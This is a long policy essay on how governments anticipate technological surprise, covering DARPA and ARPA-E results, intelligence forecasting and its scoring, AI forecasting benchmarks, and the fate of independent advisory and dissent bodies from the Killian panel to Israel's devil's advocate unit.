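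Moderna announced in October 2013 that DARPA had awarded it up to $25 million to develop drugs based on messenger RNA, which would make patients' cells produce antibodies against new diseases. Seven years later the company had a COVID-19 vaccine based on related technology. This may be DARPA's best claim to foresight, since it was preparing for infections that were still unknown. But it is hard to say how much the award mattered, because AstraZeneca had paid Moderna $240 million earlier in 2013 and government scientists outside DARPA helped design the vaccine.

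In all four cases DARPA helped create a capability rather than warn the government about what a rival was going to do. It had been funding AI research for about sixty years when DeepSeek's R1 shocked Washington, so long involvement in a field evidently does not guarantee that senior officials will hear what its researchers know.

### Survivors and missing comparisons

Any funder that backs enough projects will have some famous successes. *DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991), a report prepared for the agency, is openly a history of "selected" projects. Richard Van Atta also wrote or co-wrote the two book chapters and the review cited above, so much of the published case for DARPA comes from one historian. He is candid about AGILE and Future Combat Systems, but a longer list of failures would still not show what share of projects succeeded, or what the services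 would have done with the same money. Ruina thought ARPA had done better than the services, but he gave it a C minus when he measured it against what the money could have bought.

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, argues that the DARPA model suits research with a definite mission, on technologies still young enough to improve quickly, in fields where existing funders and companies leave good ideas unsupported. Computing in 1962 plausibly fit that description. If the argument is right, copying DARPA in a mature field with plenty of private money may achieve little.

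The best measurements are of ARPA-E, which the US Department of Energy started in 2009 as a copy of DARPA. ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank, reports a study by Goldstein and Venkatesh Narayanamurti in which ARPA-E projects were five times as likely as the department's other research projects to yield both a patent and a scientific paper. Part of that difference reflects the choice of measure. The department's science office mostly pays for basic research, which tends to produce papers, and its technology offices pay for applied work, which tends to produce patents, so an agency working between them is more likely to produce both.

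Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) made a stricter comparison in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*. They compared 25 startups that won ARPA-E money in 2010 with 1,262 other American clean energy startups. Some of these had applied to ARPA-E and narrowly failed, and others had money from a different Energy Department office. They adjusted for each company's age, technology, and earlier patents and private investment.

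From 2011 to 2014, companies that won ARPA-E funding filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Rejected applicants patented no more than anyone else, so it is unlikely that ARPA-E merely attracted inventive companies. It may still have selected the more inventive applicants. The programme director's judgement affects selection more than reviewers' scores do, and a good director may notice promise that doesn't appear in a company's records. In that case, the agency would have found inventive companies without making them more inventive. Its staff could also encourage patenting directly, and ARPA-E likes to advertise its patents.

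The business results were much less favourable. The winners did better than the rejected applicants, but the researchers detected no advantage over similar companies in private investment, survival, or the chance of a sale or stock market listing. With only 25 winners, they could easily have missed an advantage. Their estimates are consistent with the winners raising anywhere from 30 per cent less private investment than similar companies to five times as much.

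The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found clear signs of progress and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect complete success so soon from an agency with its budget. That conclusion is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any young agency.

### Copies and their customers

The startup results fit a difference Renaissance Philanthropy describes between ARPA-E and DARPA. DARPA can hand a prototype to a military service that buys equipment. ARPA-E's inventions have to compete with cheap electricity and fuel, so its staff help companies plan for the market from the start. ARPA-H, the American equivalent for health, needs regulators, hospitals and insurers to accept what it develops. Britain's ARIA and Germany's SPRIND have no single buyer either, and ARIA's methods for getting its results into use are still immature.

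Renaissance Philanthropy also concludes that these agencies slip back into ordinary grant-making when committees regain control of decisions. It compared how the six agencies operate but did not measure their results, so this conclusion is best read as experienced advice.

Two former DARPA programme managers, John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, think the copying of DARPA has gone too far. The Good Science Project's *It's a DARPA-filled Week* summarises their essay, which argues that "ARPAs for everything" will not cure all the weaknesses of American innovation.

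DARPA now has to get ahead in fields that it doesn't lead. For its AI Forge programme, it held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA (2026) drew up the resulting list of research challenges with guidance from the National Science Foundation and the American AI testing centre, then called CAISI. The list concentrates on security and reliability, and DARPA plans to revise it every six months. Bringing in the customers before the research starts is a sensible answer to the valley of death. But in the 1960s ARPA could shape computing by paying for much of the best work, whereas the companies at this workshop have far more money for AI than DARPA does.

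### Paying for students

ARPA's method depended on universities having enough scientists. In September 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised roughly $1 billion over four years. The act set aside $295 million for student loans, provided for 5,500 doctoral fellowships, and supported the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Students could borrow up to $1,000 a year, and those who became schoolteachers could have up to half their debt cancelled.

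American universities awarded roughly four times as many doctorates a year in the early 1970s as in 1958. The act contributed, but so did other federal research money and a growing student population, and the total doesn't show how much each added. The political scientist Deondra Rose credits the act's loans, which women and men could get on the same terms, with helping many more women through college, though nobody in Congress had presented that as an answer to Sputnik.

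## Making forecasts and keeping score

DARPA's money and a larger supply of scientists could help the United States reach a technology first, but a president still needed to know when a rival would have it. In 1950 that was the job of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which had misjudged the Soviet bomb and then, that June, failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South. President Truman replaced the CIA's director, Hillenkoetter, with General Walter Bedell Smith, who had been Eisenhower's chief of staff during the war. Within weeks Smith created an Office of National Estimates. It had fewer than 60 people in 1951 and mainly wrote the government's agreed judgements on matters nobody could know for certain.

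### How the agencies agreed

The State Department, the Pentagon or the president might request an estimate. Research staffs in the State Department and the armed forces sent in what they knew, and the office's analysts turned it into a draft. A board of about eight senior people, who had no administrative duties, argued over the draft with representatives of the agencies. Finally, the heads of the intelligence agencies went through the text in a meeting chaired by the CIA's director. A full estimate passed through at least eight stages, according to *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article by Sherman Kent, the Yale historian who ran the office from 1952 to 1967.

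The other chiefs could not outvote the director, and any chief who objected could put his view in a footnote, as the Air Force did over the number of Soviet missiles. The footnotes showed readers the disagreements that the agencies knew they had, but in March 1951 Kent discovered one that they did not know about.

That month the board had written that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had had in mind. Kent said about 65-35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planning chief, who had thought the phrase meant an attack was much less likely. Kent then asked his colleagues, who had spent weeks agreeing on the sentence, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20, he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

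Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings.

| Phrase | Chance that the event happens | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, replied that this gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the distinctions anyway. They had a point, because even Abbot Smith, Kent's deputy for 14 years, summarised the rules in 1969 as setting "probable" at 60 or 65 per cent, the bottom of Kent's range.

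Vague wording in forecasts could mislead leaders. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy, in writing, only that the plan had a "fair chance", and he took that as encouragement.

### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships were delivering large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September the US intelligence chiefs approved an estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). They judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They recognised that medium-range missiles on the island would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but thought that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

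The intelligence chiefs had given no odds, and Abbot Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) points out that they never even wrote that the Soviets would "probably" not do it. Readers described the judgement with different degrees of certainty. A summary in *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* calls it "unlikely", while Kent remembered it as "highly unlikely". Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote that the chiefs had ruled out a strategic base "without reservation".

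Kent defended the reasoning. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand observer reports and found eight that could be connected to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have raised an alarm, and none had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, his analysts relied on precedent, and Soviet leaders had been careful in earlier crises. He wrote that they got it wrong because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

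He had always taught analysts to guard against fixed ideas. Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes from the episode that knowing about mental traps is not enough to avoid them. The CIA's director, John McCone, had suspected that missiles were coming and pressed for the flights that found them. An elaborate procedure for reaching agreement had produced a worse answer than McCone's hunch, though people easily forget the hunches that came to nothing.

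One missed forecast proves little. If analysts give many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten should happen, and Cuba could have been one of those. Only a long record of forecasts can show whether the analysts were unlucky or judged the odds badly.

### Kent's office tries to mark its own work

Between 1955 and 1962 the agencies reviewed more than 200 of their estimates for accuracy. The reviewers judged most of them sound but did not count how many were right or wrong. The most useful review, in 1958, covered more than 80 papers on the Soviet Union and found three serious errors. The analysts had not foreseen the change in Soviet policy after Stalin's death, the 1956 uprisings in Eastern Europe or the Soviet move into the Middle East. The reviewer attributed the worst political errors to the analysts' reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc would change. Because their job was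 to prevent surprise, that reluctance was a more serious weakness than a modest error in a missile count.

The reviews stopped soon afterwards, and Kent admitted he was relieved. Abbot Smith explains why they stopped in his article. He estimated that a complete audit would cover at least 25,000 judgements. Many were about what would happen if the United States took an action it never took, so nobody could check them. Most of the rest were easy, so a high score on them would mean little, like a professional baseball team's average against amateurs. He also asked how to score a "probably" when the event did not happen.

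In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier had published a solution to the last problem, a way of scoring forecasts that give a numerical probability. The Brier score is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

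If a forecaster answers a set of questions on which the event happens 80 per cent of the time, her average score depends on the probability she gives.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The forecaster does best by saying what she believes. In this case, exaggerating and playing safe worsen her score by the same amount, so she gains nothing from cautious language.

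*How to measure metacognition*, a guide to scoring people's confidence in their own judgements, shows how to separate calibration from resolution in those scores. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. She has good resolution if she gives different odds to events that happen and events that don't. Someone who says 50 per cent about everything, when half the events occur, is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely.

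### IARPA's tournament

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, used this kind of scoring in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It paid five research teams to collect volunteers' probability forecasts on the same set of nearly 500 questions, most of them about whether an event abroad would happen by a set date. IARPA compared each team's score with that of the plain average of a control group's forecasts, and wanted the teams to do 20 per cent better in the first year and 50 per cent better by the fourth.

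The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It beat the control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, according to *Superforecasting* (2015), a book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. It also beat its university rivals by 30 to 70 per cent, and IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. These are the winner's own figures, but IARPA set the questions and had good reason to check the results.

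Mellers and Tetlock assigned volunteers at random to different conditions to measure what each feature contributed. About an hour's training improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent over a year. Volunteers learned to start with the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and then adjust for the details. Teams were about 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. Each year the project also put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. They became about 50 per cent more accurate, although one would expect their accuracy to fall if they had owed some of their earlier success to luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a study of 743 participants in the tournament and more than 150,000 forecasts, also found that skill was consistent.

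The third ingredient was a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the combined forecast further from 50 per cent. The second step was a rough correction for the fact that different people had different evidence. If two people both start at 50 per cent, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the chance to 70, their average is 70. But somebody who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 and 7 to 3, to get 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. The formula would overshoot if everyone had the same information.

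### Did amateurs beat analysts with secrets?

The tournament is best known for a claim that David Ignatius reported in *The Washington Post* in November 2013. A participant had told him that the superforecasters did about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. Ignatius gave no data, and the published research supports a narrower claim.

From 2010 the intelligence agencies ran their own prediction market on a classified network. Its users traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so the price served as a probability. They traded with points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that IARPA's tournament produced more accurate forecasts than this market. But the tournament's winners had training,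 teams and a weighting formula, and the market had none of these. We therefore can't infer much from the result about how accurate the analysts' forecasts would have been with the same formula, or conclude that secret information was worthless.

Researchers also found the market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports, but that comparison is shaky. The reports seldom contained numbers, so the researchers asked experienced readers to estimate the probabilities the reports implied, and those estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions. When the same readers gave their personal forecasts after reading the reports, they were marginally more accurate than the market.

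The best direct evidence on working analysts' forecasts comes from Canada. Alan Barnes, who ran the government assessment staff's Middle East and Africa division, had his analysts record the numerical probability behind each verbal forecast, though the finished reports left the numbers out. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts. Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, reported in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that 94 per cent were on the correct side of 50 per cent, excluding the few at exactly 50.

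The analysts' probabilities were also close to how often the events actually happened. Their errors were mostly on the side of caution, especially on hard and important questions, which Mandel attributes to pressure not to be wrong. An office can detect this bias only by keeping a record of its forecasts, and can then correct for it by moving its probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

Some of the 94 per cent must come from easy questions. One of Mandel's examples is a forecast that neither of two countries was likely to decide on an offensive war within six months, and such decisions are rare. The analysts also chose what to forecast. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but warned of "apple-orange comparisons" with Tetlock's earlier finding that political experts forecast badly. Mandel agreed that the differences between the studies ruled out quick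 explanations. It is therefore unproven that the amateurs forecast better, but the case for recording numbers doesn't depend on that.

### A market with no owner

About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the American market, but Samotin and her colleagues found that it had almost no effect on what the agencies wrote. One interviewee estimated that analysts had cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports over its whole life. The National Intelligence Council took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside a research agency's job. Funding ended in 2020. DARPA's projects face the same gap between research and adoption, known as the valley of death, but here both the inventor and the customer were intelligence organisations.

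The researchers interviewed 25 officials who knew the market or the tournament and sorted their answers by the obstacle they pointed to.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision makers' lack of interest | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Distrust of an opaque method | 8% |

The shares are rough because the researchers drew on their own contacts, and the answers came from a question about how to make future projects last. The complaints are still specific. Interviewees said analysts had no professional reason to cite the market, and one thought middle managers feared a record of "where they were inaccurate." Another had assumed the market's users were bored people without real jobs.

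The difference between a 20 and a 40 per cent chance can change a high-stakes decision, though one official argued that it seldom does. If preparing for an attack costs $1 billion and would save $3 billion if the attack came, preparing is worthwhile only when the chance of attack is above one in three. The official's argument is stronger if few forecasts reached a minister or president alongside the decision they could inform. Interviewees mostly wanted a senior champion who would ask to see the numbers, and 60 per cent supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement.

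That would be a modest rule, but a body with a legal duty to keep score would be stronger, because it could outlast the people who champion the practice. The American agencies have reviewed the accuracy of some key judgements since the 2010s. Most intelligence organisations do not track their forecasts at all, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). In December 2024 the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* was still making the case for crowd forecasting to the office that had let its prediction market close.

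### Machines as forecasters

AI models may make the crowd unnecessary. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). The leading models already outperformed the typical member of the public. Extrapolating the trend, the institute estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of more than a year. Models have improved very quickly since then, so by December 2026 the best are probably at least as good as superforecasters on such questions.

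A model can answer thousands of questions overnight, so building a scored record of its forecasts would be cheap. Testers have to ask about events that have not happened yet, because the model's training data may contain the answers to old questions. But somebody would still have to want the forecasts, and cost was not among the main obstacles that Samotin and her colleagues heard about.

### Questions that come up once

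The main objection here is that technological breaks are rare, and scores need many cases. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5 per cent a year, and a complacent forecaster says 1 per cent every year while a good one says 5. On a squared-error score, where lower is better, the complacent forecaster does slightly better in a quiet year, 0.0001 against 0.0025. When the event comes, she does worse by a much larger margin, 0.98 against 0.90. But there is a 60 per cent chance that the event doesn't come in ten years and she finishes ahead, so a minister who promoted people on that record would usually promote the wrong one.

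Pooling questions helps. Over 200 separate questions of this kind, she would finish ahead only about 6 per cent of the time if the events were independent, but breaks in one field often happen together.

Many surprises are also less unusual than they look, because people knew what was coming but misjudged the date. Abbot Smith lists forecasts of when new Soviet weapons would appear. Analysts expected jet medium bombers in 1952, and they arrived in 1954. In October 1954 they thought an intercontinental missile would probably be ready for production in about 1963, and possibly by 1960. The first entered service in 1960. In March 1953 they considered a thermonuclear test possible by mid-1955, and it came in August 1953. Smith chose the list himself and was defending his own office, but a Brier score can grade forecasts like these. If officials and researchers had put probabilities on how soon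 a Chinese company would match the leading American models, the release of DeepSeek's R1 would have given Washington some evidence about whom to listen to.

Scoring forecasts does not help with an event that nobody thought to ask about. No list of questions in 1980 would have included one about an infectious protein, and a forecaster's good record on elections and missile tests is poor evidence that they would have thought to ask about one.

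## Protecting independent advice and dissent

Someone has to raise overlooked questions, and someone in power has to take them seriously. People inside an agency often have career reasons to keep quiet, so governments have set up bodies whose job includes bringing unwelcome views to senior leaders.

| Body | Whom it advised | What it could see | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killian panel (1954–55) | President Eisenhower | Every defence project and plan | It finished its report |
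| President's Science Advisory Committee (1957–73) | The president, in confidence | Secret programmes | President Nixon abolished it |
| Office of Technology Assessment (1972–95) | Committees of Congress, mostly in public | Published research, and what agencies and companies would share | Congress stopped paying for it |
| Israel's devil's advocate unit (after 1973) | The head of military intelligence and other senior decision makers | Military intelligence's own material | Still part of military intelligence |

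### A panel with an end date

In July 1954 Eisenhower, who feared a surprise Soviet attack, authorised a study of how science could help prevent one. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recruited 42 scientists and engineers to examine American offensive weapons, air defences and intelligence. According to MIT, they had unrestricted access to defence programmes and held 307 meetings with every major defence and intelligence organisation in about five months. They delivered a 190-page report on 14 February 1955.

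The panel's best-known achievement, winning approval for the U-2 spy plane, came before its report. Lockheed had offered the light, high-flying plane to the Air Force, which turned it down in June 1954, partly because it had only one engine. Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, led the panel's intelligence group and liked the design. That November he and Killian took it to Eisenhower, who approved it and gave the project to the CIA (Pedlow and Welzenbach, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, 1992). The panel could recommend a plane the Air Force had rejected because it did not need the Air Force's consent.

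In a passage reprinted by the Air Force Historical Foundation, the written report urged the National Security Council to make the intercontinental missile a national effort "of highest priority". Eisenhower gave the missile that priority in September 1955.

The Council also assigned each agency recommendations from the report to study and answer in writing. One recommendation sent to the CIA concerned better ways of detecting hoaxes in intelligence, and the agency's reply survives in the State Department's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel*. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that on 4 August, less than six months after the panel reported, the Council took up the recommendations and the agencies' responses together.

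The panel had unusual advantages. Eisenhower had asked the question himself and wanted an answer, so the panel's success doesn't show how a president would treat advice he had not requested. Its members had other jobs to return to and no budget to defend, so they were hard to punish. But a temporary panel cannot monitor what happens after it disbands. Killian and Land partly made up for that by taking other posts. According to a history published by the CIA, they later sat on the president's intelligence advisory board and pressed the agency to create a science directorate.

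### A committee that needed the president's trust

In response to Sputnik, Eisenhower gave scientists a permanent place in the White House. In November 1957 he made Killian his science adviser and turned an older advisory group into the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members kept their university and company jobs, worked part-time on panels that could examine secret programmes, and advised the president in confidence.

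Killian could also question other experts in front of the president. That autumn the Gaither panel, another group of outsiders, warned that Soviet missiles could leave American bombers critically vulnerable by 1959 or 1960. According to a record of the Council's discussion archived by the advocacy group ICAAD, Killian began by asking whether the conclusion was valid, given the panel's estimate of the threat. It was a good question, since the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1960.

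The committee also examined Nike-Zeus, the Army's proposed defence against missiles. In *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*, Killian reported the committee's conclusion that the system could not help protect America's nuclear forces before 1964 or 1965. The Army wanted to start production, but Eisenhower funded only more development.

The arrangement broke down under Nixon, who wanted the United States to build a supersonic airliner. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, led a review in 1969 that advised against it, and the White House kept the report secret. In 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against the plane, using public information, and the following year Congress cut off its funding. Other members had criticised Nixon's missile defence plans. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

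Garwin was probably right about the plane. Concorde, its Anglo-French rival, never earned back its development costs. Nixon had a point too, because a president is unlikely to confide in advisers who then campaign against him. In 1976 Congress passed a law creating a new White House science office. The law protects the post but can't make a president listen to the person in it.

### Advice for everyone in Congress

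Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972, partly to avoid relying on the president's experts. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and appointed its director for a six-year term. It had about 200 staff and cost a little over $20 million a year by the time it closed. Its reports usually set out options without recommending one, which helped it keep the trust of both parties.

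A 1983 study found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. In 1984 the office published a paper in which Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, expressed doubt about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. The office refused the Pentagon's request to withdraw the paper, something an office under the president could hardly have done.

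Critics thought the office was slow, since a study often took more than a year and could miss the vote it was meant to inform. They also pointed out that Congress had other research staff. After the Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to shrink the government, Congress stopped funding the office. It closed in September 1995 despite its balanced board, its director's fixed term and its legal basis in the 1972 law, which Congress never repealed.

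### How often agencies die

These endings were fairly ordinary. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, counts 423 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. Of these, 250, or 59 per cent, had closed by the end of 1997. Half of the 423 had existed for ten years or less when they closed or when the data stopped.

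He then estimated how features of an agency's design affect how long it lasts. His model uses the logarithm of the lifespan, so an estimate of 0.49 for agencies created by law means that they typically last about 1.6 times (e^0.49) as long as otherwise similar ones. The table converts his other estimates the same way, with ranges calculated from his margins of error.

| Feature | Typical lifespan, compared with similar agencies | Plausible range |
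|---|---|---|
| A law created it, not an executive order | 1.6 times | 1.1–2.3 |
| It escapes the White House's normal budget review | 4.1 times | 1.5–11 |
| Appointments must be balanced between the parties | 3.2 times | 1.1–9.4 |
| Its leaders have fixed terms | 1.5 times | 0.8–2.9 |
| A board or commission runs it | 0.5 times | 0.3–0.8 |

Budget independence seems to matter a good deal, and fixed terms may not matter at all. The ranges are wide because some of the features were rare. Congress may also have given the strongest protection to agencies it already liked, although Lewis controls for what an agency does and the politics when it began.

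The figures fit advisory bodies imperfectly, because Lewis left out agencies whose only job was to advise. The Office of Technology Assessment is in his data, but the President's Science Advisory Committee isn't. He also counts an agency as ended if it lost its identity in a merger, even if other officials carried on its work. The difference between merging and ending matters less for a body valued for its independence, because analysts absorbed by a department they used to criticise may well stop criticising it.

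Politics explains many of the closures. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that an agency's yearly risk of closing rose by about 67 per cent when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. When the White House and the House of Representatives switched parties together, the risk more than tripled. His examples include the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed. Its cotton price forecasts had annoyed members of Congress, and it had also offended a powerful farm lobby and Southern conservatives.

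Offices that forecast or dissent are vulnerable to closure because their mistakes are usually easier to see than their successes. As Betts pointed out, a warning that averts an attack can look like a mistake. If officials ignore a warning and disaster follows, they have little reason to celebrate whoever was right. The work is also often secret. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) argues in its abstract that politicians close agencies only after learning about them, so the risk does not simply fall with age, and an old office can still come to the attention of someone who dislikes it.

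### The closures of 2025

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was 51 years old when that happened. It compared American military strength with that of rivals, often looking decades ahead. Andrew Marshall ran it from 1973 to 2015, under eight presidents. He questioned the CIA's estimates of the Soviet defence burden, which he thought were much too low. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) credits the office, which had about a dozen staff and a research budget of some $20 million, with anticipating China's military challenge several decades early.

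On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment to close. Breaking Defense obtained his memo, which reassigned the employees to other roles and cancelled the office's contracts (*Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). Yang warned in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) that the Pentagon would turn to short-term priorities and understand China less well.

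The office had serious critics. Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed the saving of more than $20 million a year, and Fox News (2025) reported Republican complaints that the office had done work unrelated to its mission. It had paid about $1 million to Stefan Halper, an academic who was also an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that it had kept poor records of those contracts. Its defenders could not easily point to successes. The New York Times (2025) reported that the office's research sometimes had no immediate results for the military, and quoted Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, as saying that some of Marshall's studies had gone to only one or two readers.

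Hegseth seems to have partly changed his mind. *Office of Net Assessment*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, cites an October 2025 Washington Post report that he had restored the office at a lower rank, and describes its budget as smaller. In June 2026 the Defense Department (2026) still listed the director's post among positions it had abolished or reduced in rank.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a public report called *Global Trends* every four years. Maria Langan Riekhof, who co-wrote the Hoover paper on technological surprise, used to run the group. Gabbard's office said that the latest draft broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda opposed to the president's. Without the draft, outsiders can't judge that claim. The group's 2017 report included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply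 reduced travel and slowed trade. The scenario was a good illustration, not a forecast, and few people remembered it when COVID-19 arrived. The National Intelligence Council, the group's parent body, shrank further in 2026.

A legal mandate offers only partial protection from such cuts. Congress requires the Pentagon to have an independent office that oversees weapons testing, so Hegseth could not abolish it by memo, but he could shrink it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

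### The unit that warned about Gaza

Israel's devil's advocate unit has survived for about half a century, so it is a better test of whether anyone listens to dissent. Before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields. Afterwards the service set up a small unit to argue against its own conclusions, called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, wrote in 2007 that experienced officers staffed the unit and that its memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all major decision makers. The unit could criticise any assessment but had no power to order action.

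On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports, citing Israel's Channel 12, that the head of the unit had challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia. He made this argument in papers sent to senior military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September, at an annual assessment conference on 26 September, and at a meeting with the head of military intelligence the next day.

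This account comes from a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, after events had proved him right. Still, he gave dates and said that the papers had gone to many people, which would be risky to invent. An army inquiry supports his description of the mood. According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, the inquiry found that intelligence officers had a plausible explanation for each sign, mostly that similar things had happened before.

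One sign was that Israeli SIM cards were becoming active in Gaza. According to Michigan Public (2025), Shin Bet, the domestic security service, counted 45 of them between the evening of 5 October and the last hours before the attack. Its agents discounted them because a similar number had come on a year earlier. Comparing a sign with its past frequency is sensible for one sign, but doing this separately for five signs misses how rarely they all occur together. If each appeared independently on one quiet night in ten, all five would appear together on one quiet night in 100,000. They weren't independent, since a Hamas exercise could produce several at once, but the combination still needed to be explained.

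The most specific evidence was outside the devil's advocate unit. The army had a copy of Hamas's invasion plan, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) quotes an email from a signals intelligence sergeant who warned shortly before the attack that the plan was no longer only on paper. A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports a classified army finding that the general in charge of operations had never been briefed on the plan. The head of the devil's advocate unit reportedly argued from regional politics and gave neither a date nor a method, so his superiors could have agreed with him and still expected rockets rather than an invasion. The warning would have been much harder to dismiss if someone had combined his argument with the sergeant's.

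Responsibility for warnings was also in the wrong place. According to Lawfare, Shin Bet had the main duty to warn of war from Gaza, although its core work was counterterrorism. Military intelligence, where the official dissenter worked, had a secondary role. Shin Bet's own inquiry recommended making the military responsible for such warnings. In March 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was still resisting a state commission of inquiry, which he said would be biased, so most of the evidence comes from leaks and from organisations that investigated themselves.

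### When dissent becomes a ritual

The unit's official role may have made its warnings easier to ignore, because a listener learns nothing from the objections of a devil's advocate who objects to everything. In an invented example, if there is a 2 per cent chance that the agreed view is badly wrong, the chance is still 2 per cent after such an advocate objects. An objection from a colleague who objects to half of the views that are wrong and only one in twenty of those that are right raises the chance to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.049), or about 17 per cent. A busy general might therefore reasonably give more weight to the colleague's objection.

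Leaders can also use a token dissenter to reassure themselves. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, described in *The Atlantic* in 1968 how colleagues treated George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the Vietnam War. They encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and listened politely. While the war continued, Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side.

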